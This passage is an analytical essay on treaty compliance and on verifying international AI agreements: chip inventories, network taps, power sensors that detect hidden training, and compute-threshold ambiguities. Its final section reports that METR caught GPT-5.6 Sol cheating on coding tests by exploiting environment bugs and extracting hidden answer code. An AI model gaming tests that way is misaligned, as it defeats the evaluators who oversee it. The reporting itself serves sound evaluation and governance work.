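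The ILO used the power three times in a quarter of a century, against two authoritarian governments that saw free labour organisations as a threat. Any kind of correction is difficult under such governments. The Belarusian case shows that a state can accept a moderate economic cost for years if compliance would endanger its rulers' hold on power.

### Manage or punish?

Chayes and Chayes think most breaches have causes other than a decision to cheat. The treaty may be ambiguous, the government may lack the capacity to carry it out, or social and economic conditions may have changed since it signed. Russia's CFC problem fits the last two well.

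They assume that states tend to keep their treaties, but admit that nobody can prove it statistically, since it is unclear how to weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They argue that the assumption is still plausible, because officials don't have time to constantly recalculate the national interest and so follow the existing rule. Governments also spend years shaping a treaty to suit their interests before they sign it, and many come to see those interests differently in the process.

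On this view, a supervisor should look for the cause of a breach and help remove it. Sanctions may make things worse, because a state punished for a minor violation may retaliate, and the two states may lose a treaty that was otherwise working. Chayes and Chayes also argue that openness can deter deliberate cheating without sanctions, because a state that expects to be caught expects to gain less from cheating. They accept imperfect compliance as long as the overall level is "acceptable" to the members.

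In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance is generally good and that enforcement has played little part in it. They doubt that much can be inferred from this about harder treaties. They imagine a school board member who finds that orchestras with fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes than others, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She hasn't noticed that the orchestras with fewer rehearsals have switched to easier music. Similarly, governments may have a good compliance record because they avoid signing treaties they would be tempted to break.

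A treaty's difficulty, or depth, is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. States can comply fully with a treaty that requires too little of them. Chayes and Chayes mention that the members of the whaling convention fully respected their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

To show why deeper treaties need more enforcement, Downs and colleagues use a model of two countries that would each charge a 100 percent tariff if they had no treaty. If one cheats, the other suspends cooperation for a number of periods. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

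g ≤ b × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

where g is what the cheat gains in one period, b is what it loses in each period without cooperation, n is the length of the punishment, and δ is the present value of one unit of benefit received a period later. They set δ at 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of 5 percent.

A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs a punishment that lasts two periods. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. Even if the punishment lasts forever, the two countries can sustain a cut of at most about 37 percent.

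These figures depend on the model's assumptions, and real governments can rarely calculate them. The model also assumes that every breach is deliberate, which Chayes and Chayes deny. But it shows how both sides could be right about different treaties. If g is tiny, almost any reaction is enough to deter deliberate breaches, and the breaches that remain will mostly be accidents.

But accidents don't explain every breach. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, which limits air pollution in Europe, is clearly worded. Its members never disagreed about what it meant, and they had plenty of time to prepare. Several, including rich countries with capable administrations, still exceeded their limits.

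The Montreal Protocol gives each side some support. It was a deep treaty that required countries to give up whole groups of useful chemicals, and its committee spent most of its time on help and persuasion. But according to Victor, many developing countries joined because the treaty restricted trade with outsiders. He also found that some governments were wary of a strong non-compliance procedure because the limits were so demanding that they weren't sure they could comply.

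### Does supervision change what states do?

Statistical studies can also overstate a rule's effect if the countries that accept it would mostly have followed it anyway. Suppose that 45 of the 50 countries that accept a rule comply with it, compared with 20 of the 50 that don't accept it. The rule seems to raise compliance by 50 percentage points. But if 42 of the 50 countries that accepted it would have complied anyway, it raised their compliance by only 6 points.

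Political scientists have debated this problem using data from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A country that accepts Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty promises not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Beth Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, followed IMF members over about three decades up to 1997 and found that those that had accepted the obligation were less likely to impose restrictions. They also complied more when others in their region did. She thought they complied to protect their reputation with investors, and that pressure from the IMF mattered less.

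In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein reanalysed the case with a statistical model that covered both the decision to accept Article VIII and later behaviour. The model allowed for causes researchers can't observe directly, such as a government's private commitment to open markets. Most of the apparent effect then disappeared. She concluded that the commitment itself did little to constrain states and mainly identified those already inclined to comply.

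Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year, in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They matched countries that had accepted the obligation with similar countries that hadn't, and still found a substantial effect. They also pointed out that a treaty can attract well-behaved states and improve their behaviour further. Neither method is fully convincing, because matching can't allow for unmeasured differences and von Stein's result depends on strong assumptions about how the unmeasured causes are distributed. The dispute is a good reason to distrust simple comparisons of members with non-members.

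Cosette Creamer and Simmons (2019) looked more directly at supervision in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* States that join the UN Convention against Torture must report to a committee of experts, which questions them in public but can't punish them. Creamer and Simmons collected data on these reports and found that torture became less widespread as countries went through more of these reviews.

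The study suggests that the reviews work mostly through domestic politics. Campaigners write shadow reports, newspapers cover the committee's criticism, and members of parliament use it to argue for new laws. This makes the result more believable, but governments that are already reforming may also report more diligently, which could explain part of it. The study used statistical methods to try to allow for this, since nobody can assign reviews at random. If reviews do work through domestic politics, they will probably do less in a country where campaigners and journalists can't work freely.

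Publicity can have a much stronger effect when money is at stake. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a group of governments that sets non-binding standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Since 2010 it has regularly published lists of countries with serious weaknesses. At first it opened a review if a country scored badly on at least ten of its sixteen most important standards.

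Julia Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that blacklisted countries made it a crime to finance terrorism significantly faster than other countries did. She argues that international banks treat a listing as a sign of risk and move business elsewhere, which makes it expensive for a country to stay on the list.

The FATF itself does not penalize countries on its milder "grey" list, but banks in effect do. For the few countries on its "black" list, the FATF can call on governments to apply countermeasures, which is plainly coercive. Morse's main result is about whether governments pass laws, and a government that wants to get off a list can pass a law and then neglect to enforce it. Listing also puts less pressure on a country that has few dealings with foreign banks or is too large for them to avoid.

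### The return of CFC-11

The ban on CFCs faced a new test after countries had closed their factories. CFC-11 was once widely used to make insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production of it since 2006, so its concentration in the air should have fallen steadily. Stephen Montzka and colleagues (2018), in *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11*, found that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent, and concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

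Within months the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 in foam because it was cheaper and worked better. In *Increase in CFC-11 Emissions from Eastern China Based on Atmospheric Observations* (2019), Matthew Rigby and colleagues then used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace an increase of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. There were too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest.

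The Chinese government inspected foam producers, closed illegal plants and promised better monitoring. The members of the Montreal Protocol discussed the emissions and asked for more information, but did not penalize China. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, or 26 percent, between 2018 and 2019. *A Decline in Global CFC-11 Emissions during 2018–2019* (Montzka et al., 2021) reports that this returned them to roughly their average for 2008 to 2012.

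The timing strongly suggests that the discovery led to the correction, but the circumstances were favourable. Private companies had apparently broken the rule for a small saving, and the government had the means to stop them and little reason to protect them. Scientists could measure the gas from outside the country. Even so, the first published evidence came about six years after the increase began, a delay the ozone layer could tolerate, and much of the illegal CFC-11 is still in the walls of buildings and will slowly leak out.

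### When cheating pays quickly

Correction without coercion is most likely to work when the government wants to comply and it or a donor can afford the remedy. It also helps if outsiders can see the breach, and if the state depends on someone who will care about it, such as voters or banks. A government that has chosen to cheat may still give way if it gains little from cheating. Marauhn generally supports the cooperative approach, but he thinks a treaty needs harsher sanctions as a last resort for a state that is really unwilling to comply.

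Time matters as much as willingness. In the formula from Downs and colleagues, the cheat enjoys its gain for only one period before the other side reacts. Suppose instead that a cheat enjoys the same gain every year for k years, and that the others then stop cooperating for good. Cheating fails to pay only if the yearly gain is no more than δᵏ / (1 − δᵏ) times the yearly loss that follows. With the same interest rate of 5 percent, the limits are:

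| Years before others react | Largest yearly gain that the threat can deter, as a multiple of the later yearly loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 1.5 |

Fast detection can therefore partly substitute for a heavier penalty, but only if somebody reacts. A threat is about five times as effective when inspectors report a breach within one year as when they take five. The other states can stop cooperating without a sanctions clause, but doing so is coercive if it deprives the cheating state of something it was owed.

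The calculation also assumes that the other parties can still hurt a state after it cheats. If the breach brings a lasting military advantage, they may not dare to react, or may have nothing left to withhold. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Two decades of offers and severe sanctions have not persuaded it to give up its weapons.

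When a state breaches a treaty to gain an advantage, action plans and technical help have to come before it has fully gained that advantage. The IAEA estimates that a state with plutonium metal could turn it into bomb parts in seven to ten days, whereas the Montreal Protocol gives a country three months to answer the secretariat's first letter about a possible breach.

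## What facts would an AI supervisor need?

Training a frontier AI model usually takes months, so a supervisor has about that long to notice a forbidden training run before the state has the finished model. An article in War on the Rocks works through a demanding example in which the United States and China promise to declare in advance every training run above a certain amount of computation, and to let monitors follow it. Both may keep building better models, but each gets a warning of what the other is doing. A jointly controlled technical secretariat receives records of chip use and compares them with chip inventories. If something looks wrong, it asks for access.

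### Four claims to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out what such a secretariat would have to establish. They started from a framework that the IAEA uses and adapted it to chips. In their scheme, companies and governments declare which large clusters they own (a cluster is a group of chips that work together) and what they use them for. "Large" means thousands of high-end AI chips, and a large use keeps that many chips busy for several months. The monitors then check four claims:

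1. The declared work took place as described. For example, the model that a company declares really came from the code and data it named.
2. The declared work has the properties that the agreement requires. The training data might have to exclude certain biological sequences, or the model might have to pass a safety test.
3. Known data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. Nobody has a large hidden data centre, or a large collection of chips scattered over many sites, that could break the rules.

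If all four claims are true, no large-scale use of chips can have broken the agreement. A cheat will look for the claim that monitors check least reliably. If monitors would catch a false statement about declared work 95 percent of the time but a hidden data centre only 30 percent of the time, the scheme has only about a 30 percent chance of catching such a cheat. The IAEA's inspections in Iraq had this kind of gap at undeclared sites.

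The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes rules in several countries that require AI developers to report on their own systems, but says these reports don't replace outside oversight.

To check the third claim, monitors would do something like the IAEA's bookkeeping. They would estimate how much computation a cluster could have done and subtract the work its owner declared. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that cloud companies could apply to each customer:

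computation = peak speed of one chip × utilisation × running time × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip actually reaches. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and runs for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation. It does about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the owner's declared jobs add up to 2.5 × 10²⁵, about a fifth of the computation is unexplained. But if utilisation was 35 percent, the total falls to 2.7 × 10²⁵ and the gap shrinks by almost two thirds.

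Cloud companies' allocation logs and billing records show how many chips a customer had and for how long. How heavily the customer used them is harder to establish from outside. The companies would also have to share information, because a customer that splits its work among several of them looks small to each.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, which they call layers. Each could in principle check all four claims without the others.

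| Layer | What it observes | Does it exist today? | Whose cooperation does it need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The code and data a chip processes | Limited versions do, but probably not secure enough against a state | Chip makers and the operator of the data centre |
| Network taps | Data travelling between chips, or in and out of the data centre | As designs and pilots | The operator, and both sides to vet the devices |
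| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature, electromagnetic signals | Sensors do, but methods for interpreting them are experimental | The operator, and both sides to vet the devices |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know and decide to report | Yes, in other fields | The government, to protect employees, and the employees |
| Interviews | What employees reveal when questioned | Yes, in other fields | The government and the employer |
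| National intelligence | Communications, computer networks, human sources | Yes | Not the state under observation |

A security feature called secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software. That software could make the chip sign a record of every job, showing which model came from which code and data. A related feature, confidential computing, prevents even the chip's owner from reading or interfering with a job. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions. The UK AI Security Institute has used the technique to run confidential safety tests on a model, in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy tools.

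These features can detect more than any outside device, but they have a poor security record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules, even though the module was highly certified. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in technologies of this kind made by itself and its competitor AMD. Engineers often can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still classes confidential computing on AI chips as needing research and development before anyone could use it for governance.

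Separate devices avoid some of this trouble. Engineers can design them for security instead of speed and add them to chips already in use. A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing through a cable, and monitors compare the sample with what the declared work should produce. Taps on every link between chips would capture the most data, but they would require new versions of some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre. A power sensor is simpler but reveals less. To check whether a declared training run happened, monitors would also have to rerun random pieces of it on other chips and see whether the results roughly matched.

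The three layers that depend on people rely on the difficulty of keeping hundreds of employees quiet. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. A whistleblower programme could let employees see some of the claims their employer makes and meet monitors regularly in person. In interviews, monitors would look for inconsistencies between employees' stories. Both methods could start without new technology, but they work badly if a state picks a small, loyal team and watches it closely. They will also weaken if AI systems take over more of the work, because fewer people will need to know about a secret project.

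Intelligence agencies can work without the suspected state's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods into those that need little or no access to the suspected country, those that need its approval and those that need rules about hardware. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, as it did with the American satellite images of North Korea. Other governments may find such evidence hard to check, and an agency that reveals it may lose its source.

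The protection six layers give depends on whether they fail independently. If three layers each miss a violation 40 percent of the time and their failures are unrelated, all three will miss it about 6 percent of the time. If the same cause defeats all three, the figure stays at 40 percent. A government that vets and watches its employees weakens both whistleblowing and interviews, so these two layers probably add less to each other than a tap adds to either. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent" and say they could sketch a plausible answer to every weakness they identified. They also expect the technical layers to be fairly easy to get around until engineers have built them and others have tried to break them.

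### Letting inspectors in

Governments that wanted an agreement soon could use inspectors in place of some verification technology that isn't ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that the great majority of the methods they studied needed years of research first, but that physical access can often substitute for them.

Locating chips is the clearest example. Servers around the world could establish roughly where a chip is by sending it signals and timing its replies, because the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. This works only if nobody can extract the secret key that identifies the chip. Inspectors could instead visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart say these inspections could begin immediately.

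Inspectors could also check how the chips are connected. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that only answer users' questions in text. If a group of, say, 128 chips has fast connections inside the group but a very slow one to the outside, it can answer questions but can't contribute efficiently to a large training run elsewhere. Inspectors can check the cables and equipment without seeing any code. This method also limits what the chips can do, so it goes beyond fact-finding.

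Scher and Thiergart conclude that verification of many agreements is probably feasible, even at short notice, if there is substantial political will. Their conclusion depends heavily on that condition. North Korea refused exactly this kind of access, and a modern data centre contains more that a government would want to protect than a waste store does. Counting is also not enough, because it can show that a cluster has 10,000 chips and that they are all still there, but not which model they trained last month.

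### Experiments and pilots in 2026

Researchers have begun to test whether they can answer that kind of question with electrical measurements. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a current probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. During that time the chip was idle, training a model or running one (inference). The experiment treated idling and inference as permitted work. Kimpson trained a program only on measurements of permitted work, and it raised an alarm at anything else.

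The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When he ran it as a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, typically three seconds after they began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

That is a very good result for one chip. But if 10,000 chips were monitored with the same false alarm rate, the data centre would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so a real system would have to combine the signals or wait longer before reacting. Kimpson trained a model with 168 million parameters, about one six-thousandth the size of a trillion-parameter model. He also didn't test the detector against an operator who keeps adjusting a disguise until it gets through.

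The method also depends on an accurate recording of permitted work. If the recording leaves out some of that work, the problem is easy to notice because the monitor raises constant alarms, but if the operator corrupts the recording, the monitor may miss hidden training. Inspectors would therefore need enough control over the data centre to make a clean recording, which again requires physical access.

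Kimpson also describes two experiments from 2026 in which programs learned from labelled examples of training. Gargiulo and Kulp's program identified training correctly 97 percent of the time on kinds of model that were not in its examples, and Rahman and Tajdari's scored 98 percent across nine types of chip. Rahman and Tajdari's program detected only 43 percent of training when it was disguised in one way that the program had not learned from. Gargiulo and Kulp's also did worse against a similar disguise, but a second test brought its detection rate back to at least 98 percent.

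Other groups are building larger pilots. The hardware engineering firm Amodo describes two in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo is combining network taps with reruns of declared work on a rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates a test site with H100 servers. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the system, controls the test plan there and publishes failures as well as successes. Both descriptions come from the developers and include no results. But the red team's independent control over the test is a good sign, because there is little evidence that a monitoring device is secure if only its makers have tried to defeat it.

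A government is also unlikely to trust a device that only its rival's engineers have examined. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, November 2026) considers how the two countries could develop verification methods both would trust. The twelve Chinese and Western researchers who wrote it want to turn broad goals into claims that can be checked, and they discuss three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

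The names seem to divide the methods by the source of the evidence. Oversight would cover inspectors and whistleblowers, proof would cover calculations that another party can check, and infrastructure would cover taps and sensors. Combining the methods would let two governments start with those they already accept and add others as engineers test them. Shih and colleagues say that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and contact with officials and industry.

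### Assurance and secrets

To confirm that a training run stayed below the agreed limit, a monitor may ask how many chips the cluster has, how they connect, how busy they are and what data they exchange. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a laboratory organises its most valuable process. The article draws on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is so rare. States need to see enough to trust each other, but what they see may help them in a later war.

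Rerunning declared work is riskier still, because it requires the model itself. Someone who copies a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can run the model, whereas a visitor who sees a missile doesn't acquire one.

Several researchers therefore propose telling monitors only whether a party has complied. In the general approach described in Lawfare, an online magazine on law and national security, one party runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other can confirm that the program, data and result are genuine while seeing only the result. Dong, writing from the Chinese side in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, likewise calls for independent checks that don't expose model weights or trade secrets.

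Baker and colleagues describe a building where this could happen without relying on the security of the inspected state's own chips. The monitors provide and guard the computers, so they know nobody has tampered with the test. The inspected state controls the exits and communication lines, so it knows what leaves. The monitors can therefore test a whole model and take out only a "yes" or "no". The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* also includes a mutually verified data centre in one workable scheme, along with simple verification hardware in ordinary data centres.

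The monitors still need to know that the state has brought the right data to the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to do this:

1. Taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world calculate a hash of the traffic. A hash is a short code that works like a fingerprint. If anyone changes the data, the hash no longer matches, but nobody can reconstruct the data from it.
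2. The monitors receive only the hashes. Optical splitters let the operator watch everything that goes to them.
3. Later, the monitors pick hashes at random, and the operator sends the original data to a secure building for testing.

Checking a sample of the records can be enough, as with random site inspections. With 3,200 random checks, the monitors have a 96 percent chance of detecting an operator who has misreported one record in a thousand, however many records there are. Cankaya and colleagues have designed the device but not built it. They think a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months. The device would expose the results of secret work when they leave the data centre, but it would not detect the work directly. Inspectors would still have to check that there is no other connection.

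*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a similar separation between capturing evidence and evaluating it, so the people who collect the records never need to read them. The evaluation takes place in rooms with no connection to the outside.

However, a sealed program that reports only "no" has already applied the rule to the facts, so whoever wrote the program has done some of the interpretation. Other governments can't examine the evidence and disagree, whereas they can with the test-ban organisation's seismic data. Baker and colleagues mention a compromise in which human auditors get a fixed amount of further information, such as which part of a declaration needs another look. Each addition makes the finding easier to understand but also reveals a little more of the evidence.

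Even short answers can reveal something over time. If monitors get one report for each training run, the dates show how often a laboratory trains new models, and may show much more when combined with satellite pictures, job advertisements and electricity use. Reporting on a fixed schedule would hide the timing, but if reports were monthly, monitors might learn of a violation up to a month late. The War on the Rocks article adds that better software for detecting forbidden training will also be better at extracting secrets from permitted data, including data that monitors stored years earlier.

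The article proposes a standard it calls "filterability", under which the inspected state should be able to check for itself what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. A promise that inspectors will ignore what they don't need is not enough. Cankaya's splitters are an attempt to meet this standard for a single device. The article calls it "conjecture" whether a whole monitoring system could meet it against a hostile government.

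### Counting chips and counting plutonium

Nuclear inspectors can weigh the material they monitor. The nearest equivalent in AI is the chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, and identified the buildings that house about 15 percent of the total, or roughly three million chips.

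Koopmanschap and Barten think that further research could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000. The comparison with the IAEA's "material unaccounted for" shows how much work the first inventory would involve, though it is a little unfair, because no treaty has yet required owners to declare anything and Epoch AI had to rely largely on public sources.

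New chips should be easier to follow. Only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits, TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a few factories could record almost every new chip and follow it to a data centre, so Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret buildings.

A search for buildings works only above a certain size. Koopmanschap and Barten compare facilities by the number of H100 chips that would give the same computing power:

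| H100 equivalents | Power use | What an aircraft or satellite might see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Large cooling equipment, unusual for a building of this size |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled units that are hard to tell from those on other buildings |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with no noticeable external cooling |

Electricity use doesn't help much in finding the smaller sites, since millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as 100 of these chips. The table covers only sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that even a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if somebody tried to hide it. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other parts of a monitoring system do. But their lower limit for satellites comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies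 may be able to find smaller sites.

Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training could let a developer split one large run across several groups of about 5,000 chips instead of using one large site. Inspectors might then have to visit many more data centres, most of which would be doing nothing wrong.

Algorithms can't be counted. Baker and colleagues considered tracking algorithms or electricity instead of chips, but decided against it because algorithms take up almost no space and electricity has too many other uses. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be about as useful for a bomb next year as this year, but better algorithms let the same number of chips train a more capable model, so a limit on computation restricts capability less each year unless somebody updates it.

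Computation also leaves fewer traces than nuclear work, which IAEA inspectors can detect years later by sampling surfaces. Once an operator has erased a chip's memory, there may be no similar evidence to find, so monitors need a witness or a device that was recording at the time. A delay in granting access could therefore do much more damage than in nuclear inspections.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say that nuclear weapons are one kind of weapon, while AI has uses throughout the economy, and that private companies do much of the AI research. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can still be useful, because it helps to know when a successful nuclear policy probably won't work for AI. The IAEA's particle samples have no obvious AI counterpart,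 but its combination of declarations, seals, cameras and random checks seems to carry over fairly well.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) is more optimistic. It concludes that preparation could reduce the foreseeable problems of AI verification to a level that nuclear arms control has managed successfully. Governments would need affordable ways to check chips during an inspection without exposing secrets. They would also need to set up an incomplete system early, with the authority to close its gaps quickly once there is political will. The IAEA also began with an incomplete system, but it took six years after the discoveries in Iraq to produce the Additional Protocol, and states can still decline it.

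## When does an AI measurement show a breach?

Monitors can count a company's chips and measure how heavily they are used, but they also need a rule to tell whether the results show a breach. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a draft treaty whose main rules are numerical. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people until someone knows how to do it safely.

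| Activity | Computation | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any run below those limits | Above 10²² FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Any smaller run | Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight |

Post-training means training a model further after its first main training run. In the draft, the term also covers all further training of models that existed before the agreement.

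The limits are low. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict these before training. Computing operations, by contrast, are relatively easy to define and measure.

### The same chips, legal or banned

Suppose a company runs 2,000 chips for 30 days, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If the chips worked at full speed all month, they would do

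2,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Chips never reach their peak speed for a whole training run, so the finding depends on their utilisation.

| Utilisation | Computation | Result under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP | Legal, if the company had approval |
| 19.3% | 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Exactly at the limit |
| 40% | 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

Inspectors could count the chips exactly and still not know which row applies, because the amount of computation also depends on utilisation. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can vary from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and the programming. If the monitors estimate utilisation at 18 percent, give or take three percentage points, the company did between 7.8 × 10²³ and 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the limit lies inside that range.

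Better instruments would narrow the range, but they wouldn't settle which operations to count. Chips often repeat a calculation during training because this can be quicker than fetching the earlier result from memory. Suppose the run needed 8 × 10²³ different operations and the chips did a third of them twice. The total would be about 1.07 × 10²⁴. The draft counts "the number of mathematical operations done", which seems to include repeats, but the usual rule of thumb, six FLOP per parameter per token, leaves them out. A company that estimated its total this way could honestly report a run as legal even though the monitors' measurements put it over the limit.

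Drafters can settle some of these questions in advance. Chips work faster when they use shorter, less precise numbers, so a company might do 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations on 8-bit numbers and describe them as equivalent to 0.8 × 10²⁴ operations on the more common 16-bit numbers. The draft closes this loophole by using whichever count is higher.

### What belongs to a training run?

The draft defines a training run as any computation that optimises an AI's parameters. This includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which a model tries things and learns from rewards) and large searches for good training settings, if these update the parameters. A company can't avoid the limits by calling its training something else.

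The draft is less clear about when several runs count as one. A company might train a new model with 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP and then post-train it with 9 × 10²². Each run is below its own limit, but together they come to 1.04 × 10²⁴. Neither the draft's definitions nor its article on training explains when to add runs together. The literal text seems to allow both runs. A rival government would point out that the company has made a single model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

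The company could go further and divide the work into 120 stages of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP each, starting every stage from the model saved at the end of the previous one. The total would be 1.08 × 10²⁴ FLOP, yet no stage would be large enough to need approval. Most people would probably call this one training run, but they would be relying on the purpose of the limit, because the definition doesn't mention stages.

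Requiring approval avoids part of this problem. Under the draft, a run above 10²² FLOP can't start until American and Chinese inspectors have both agreed in writing. Either group could refuse a suspicious series of runs without having to prove a breach. This protects the limit well, but it also lets each government's inspectors hold up a rival's legitimate work.

Text generated by another model is harder to classify. Baker and colleagues note that generating such data may become an increasingly large part of training. Running a language model takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 400 billion parameters uses 8 × 10²³ FLOP to generate a trillion tokens. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on that text takes another 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The training alone is within the limit, but the total is over it.

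Writing the text doesn't change any parameters, so it probably doesn't count under the draft's definition. In reinforcement learning, however, a model also writes large amounts of text as part of the process that updates its parameters. The same trillion tokens might therefore count if a model wrote them during the training run, but not if it wrote them a week earlier.

One reason to always include the computation used to write training text is that it contributed to what the new model can do. But a model may produce text for customers that somebody later uses for training, so monitors would have to trace the origin of every data set.

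A safety margin could make some of these disputes less important. Baker and colleagues worry that a state could commit a small violation in its declared work and another in its undeclared work that together amount to a large one. They suggest setting the limit for each part at half the overall limit. The same could be done for training and data generation, although honest companies would then lose part of their allowance even if they did only one of the two.

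### Three scores from one test

A treaty could instead restrict models by what they can do. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "50 percent time horizon", which is how long people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). It doesn't measure how long the model itself runs.

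The test had over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

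The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts. Suppose a treaty required monitoring for models with a time horizon above 40 hours and banned those above 160 hours, roughly a working week and a working month. The same test runs would then support three different findings:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | Finding under the invented treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
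| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Unrestricted |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Monitored |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Banned |

Even if governments had agreed to leave the cheating out, the interval of 13 to 11,400 hours would be compatible with all three findings.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring whether a model can do a programmer's job. Under a treaty, though, this would reward a developer whose model cheats, because more cheating would mean a lower score and fewer restrictions. Counting cheating as success could overstate the model's ability, since a model that finds the answer in hidden code hasn't shown that it could write the program. But finding the code does take some skill at getting around security. Negotiators might want to count that skill in a treaty about cyberattacks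 but not in one about automated research.

The treaty would also have to specify how inspectors give the test, because, according to METR, the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research, and that it fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI. These grounds are reasonable for a scientific judgement but would be weaker for clearing a state of a treaty violation, because the scores came from the party under examination and a secret breakthrough would depart from the trend.

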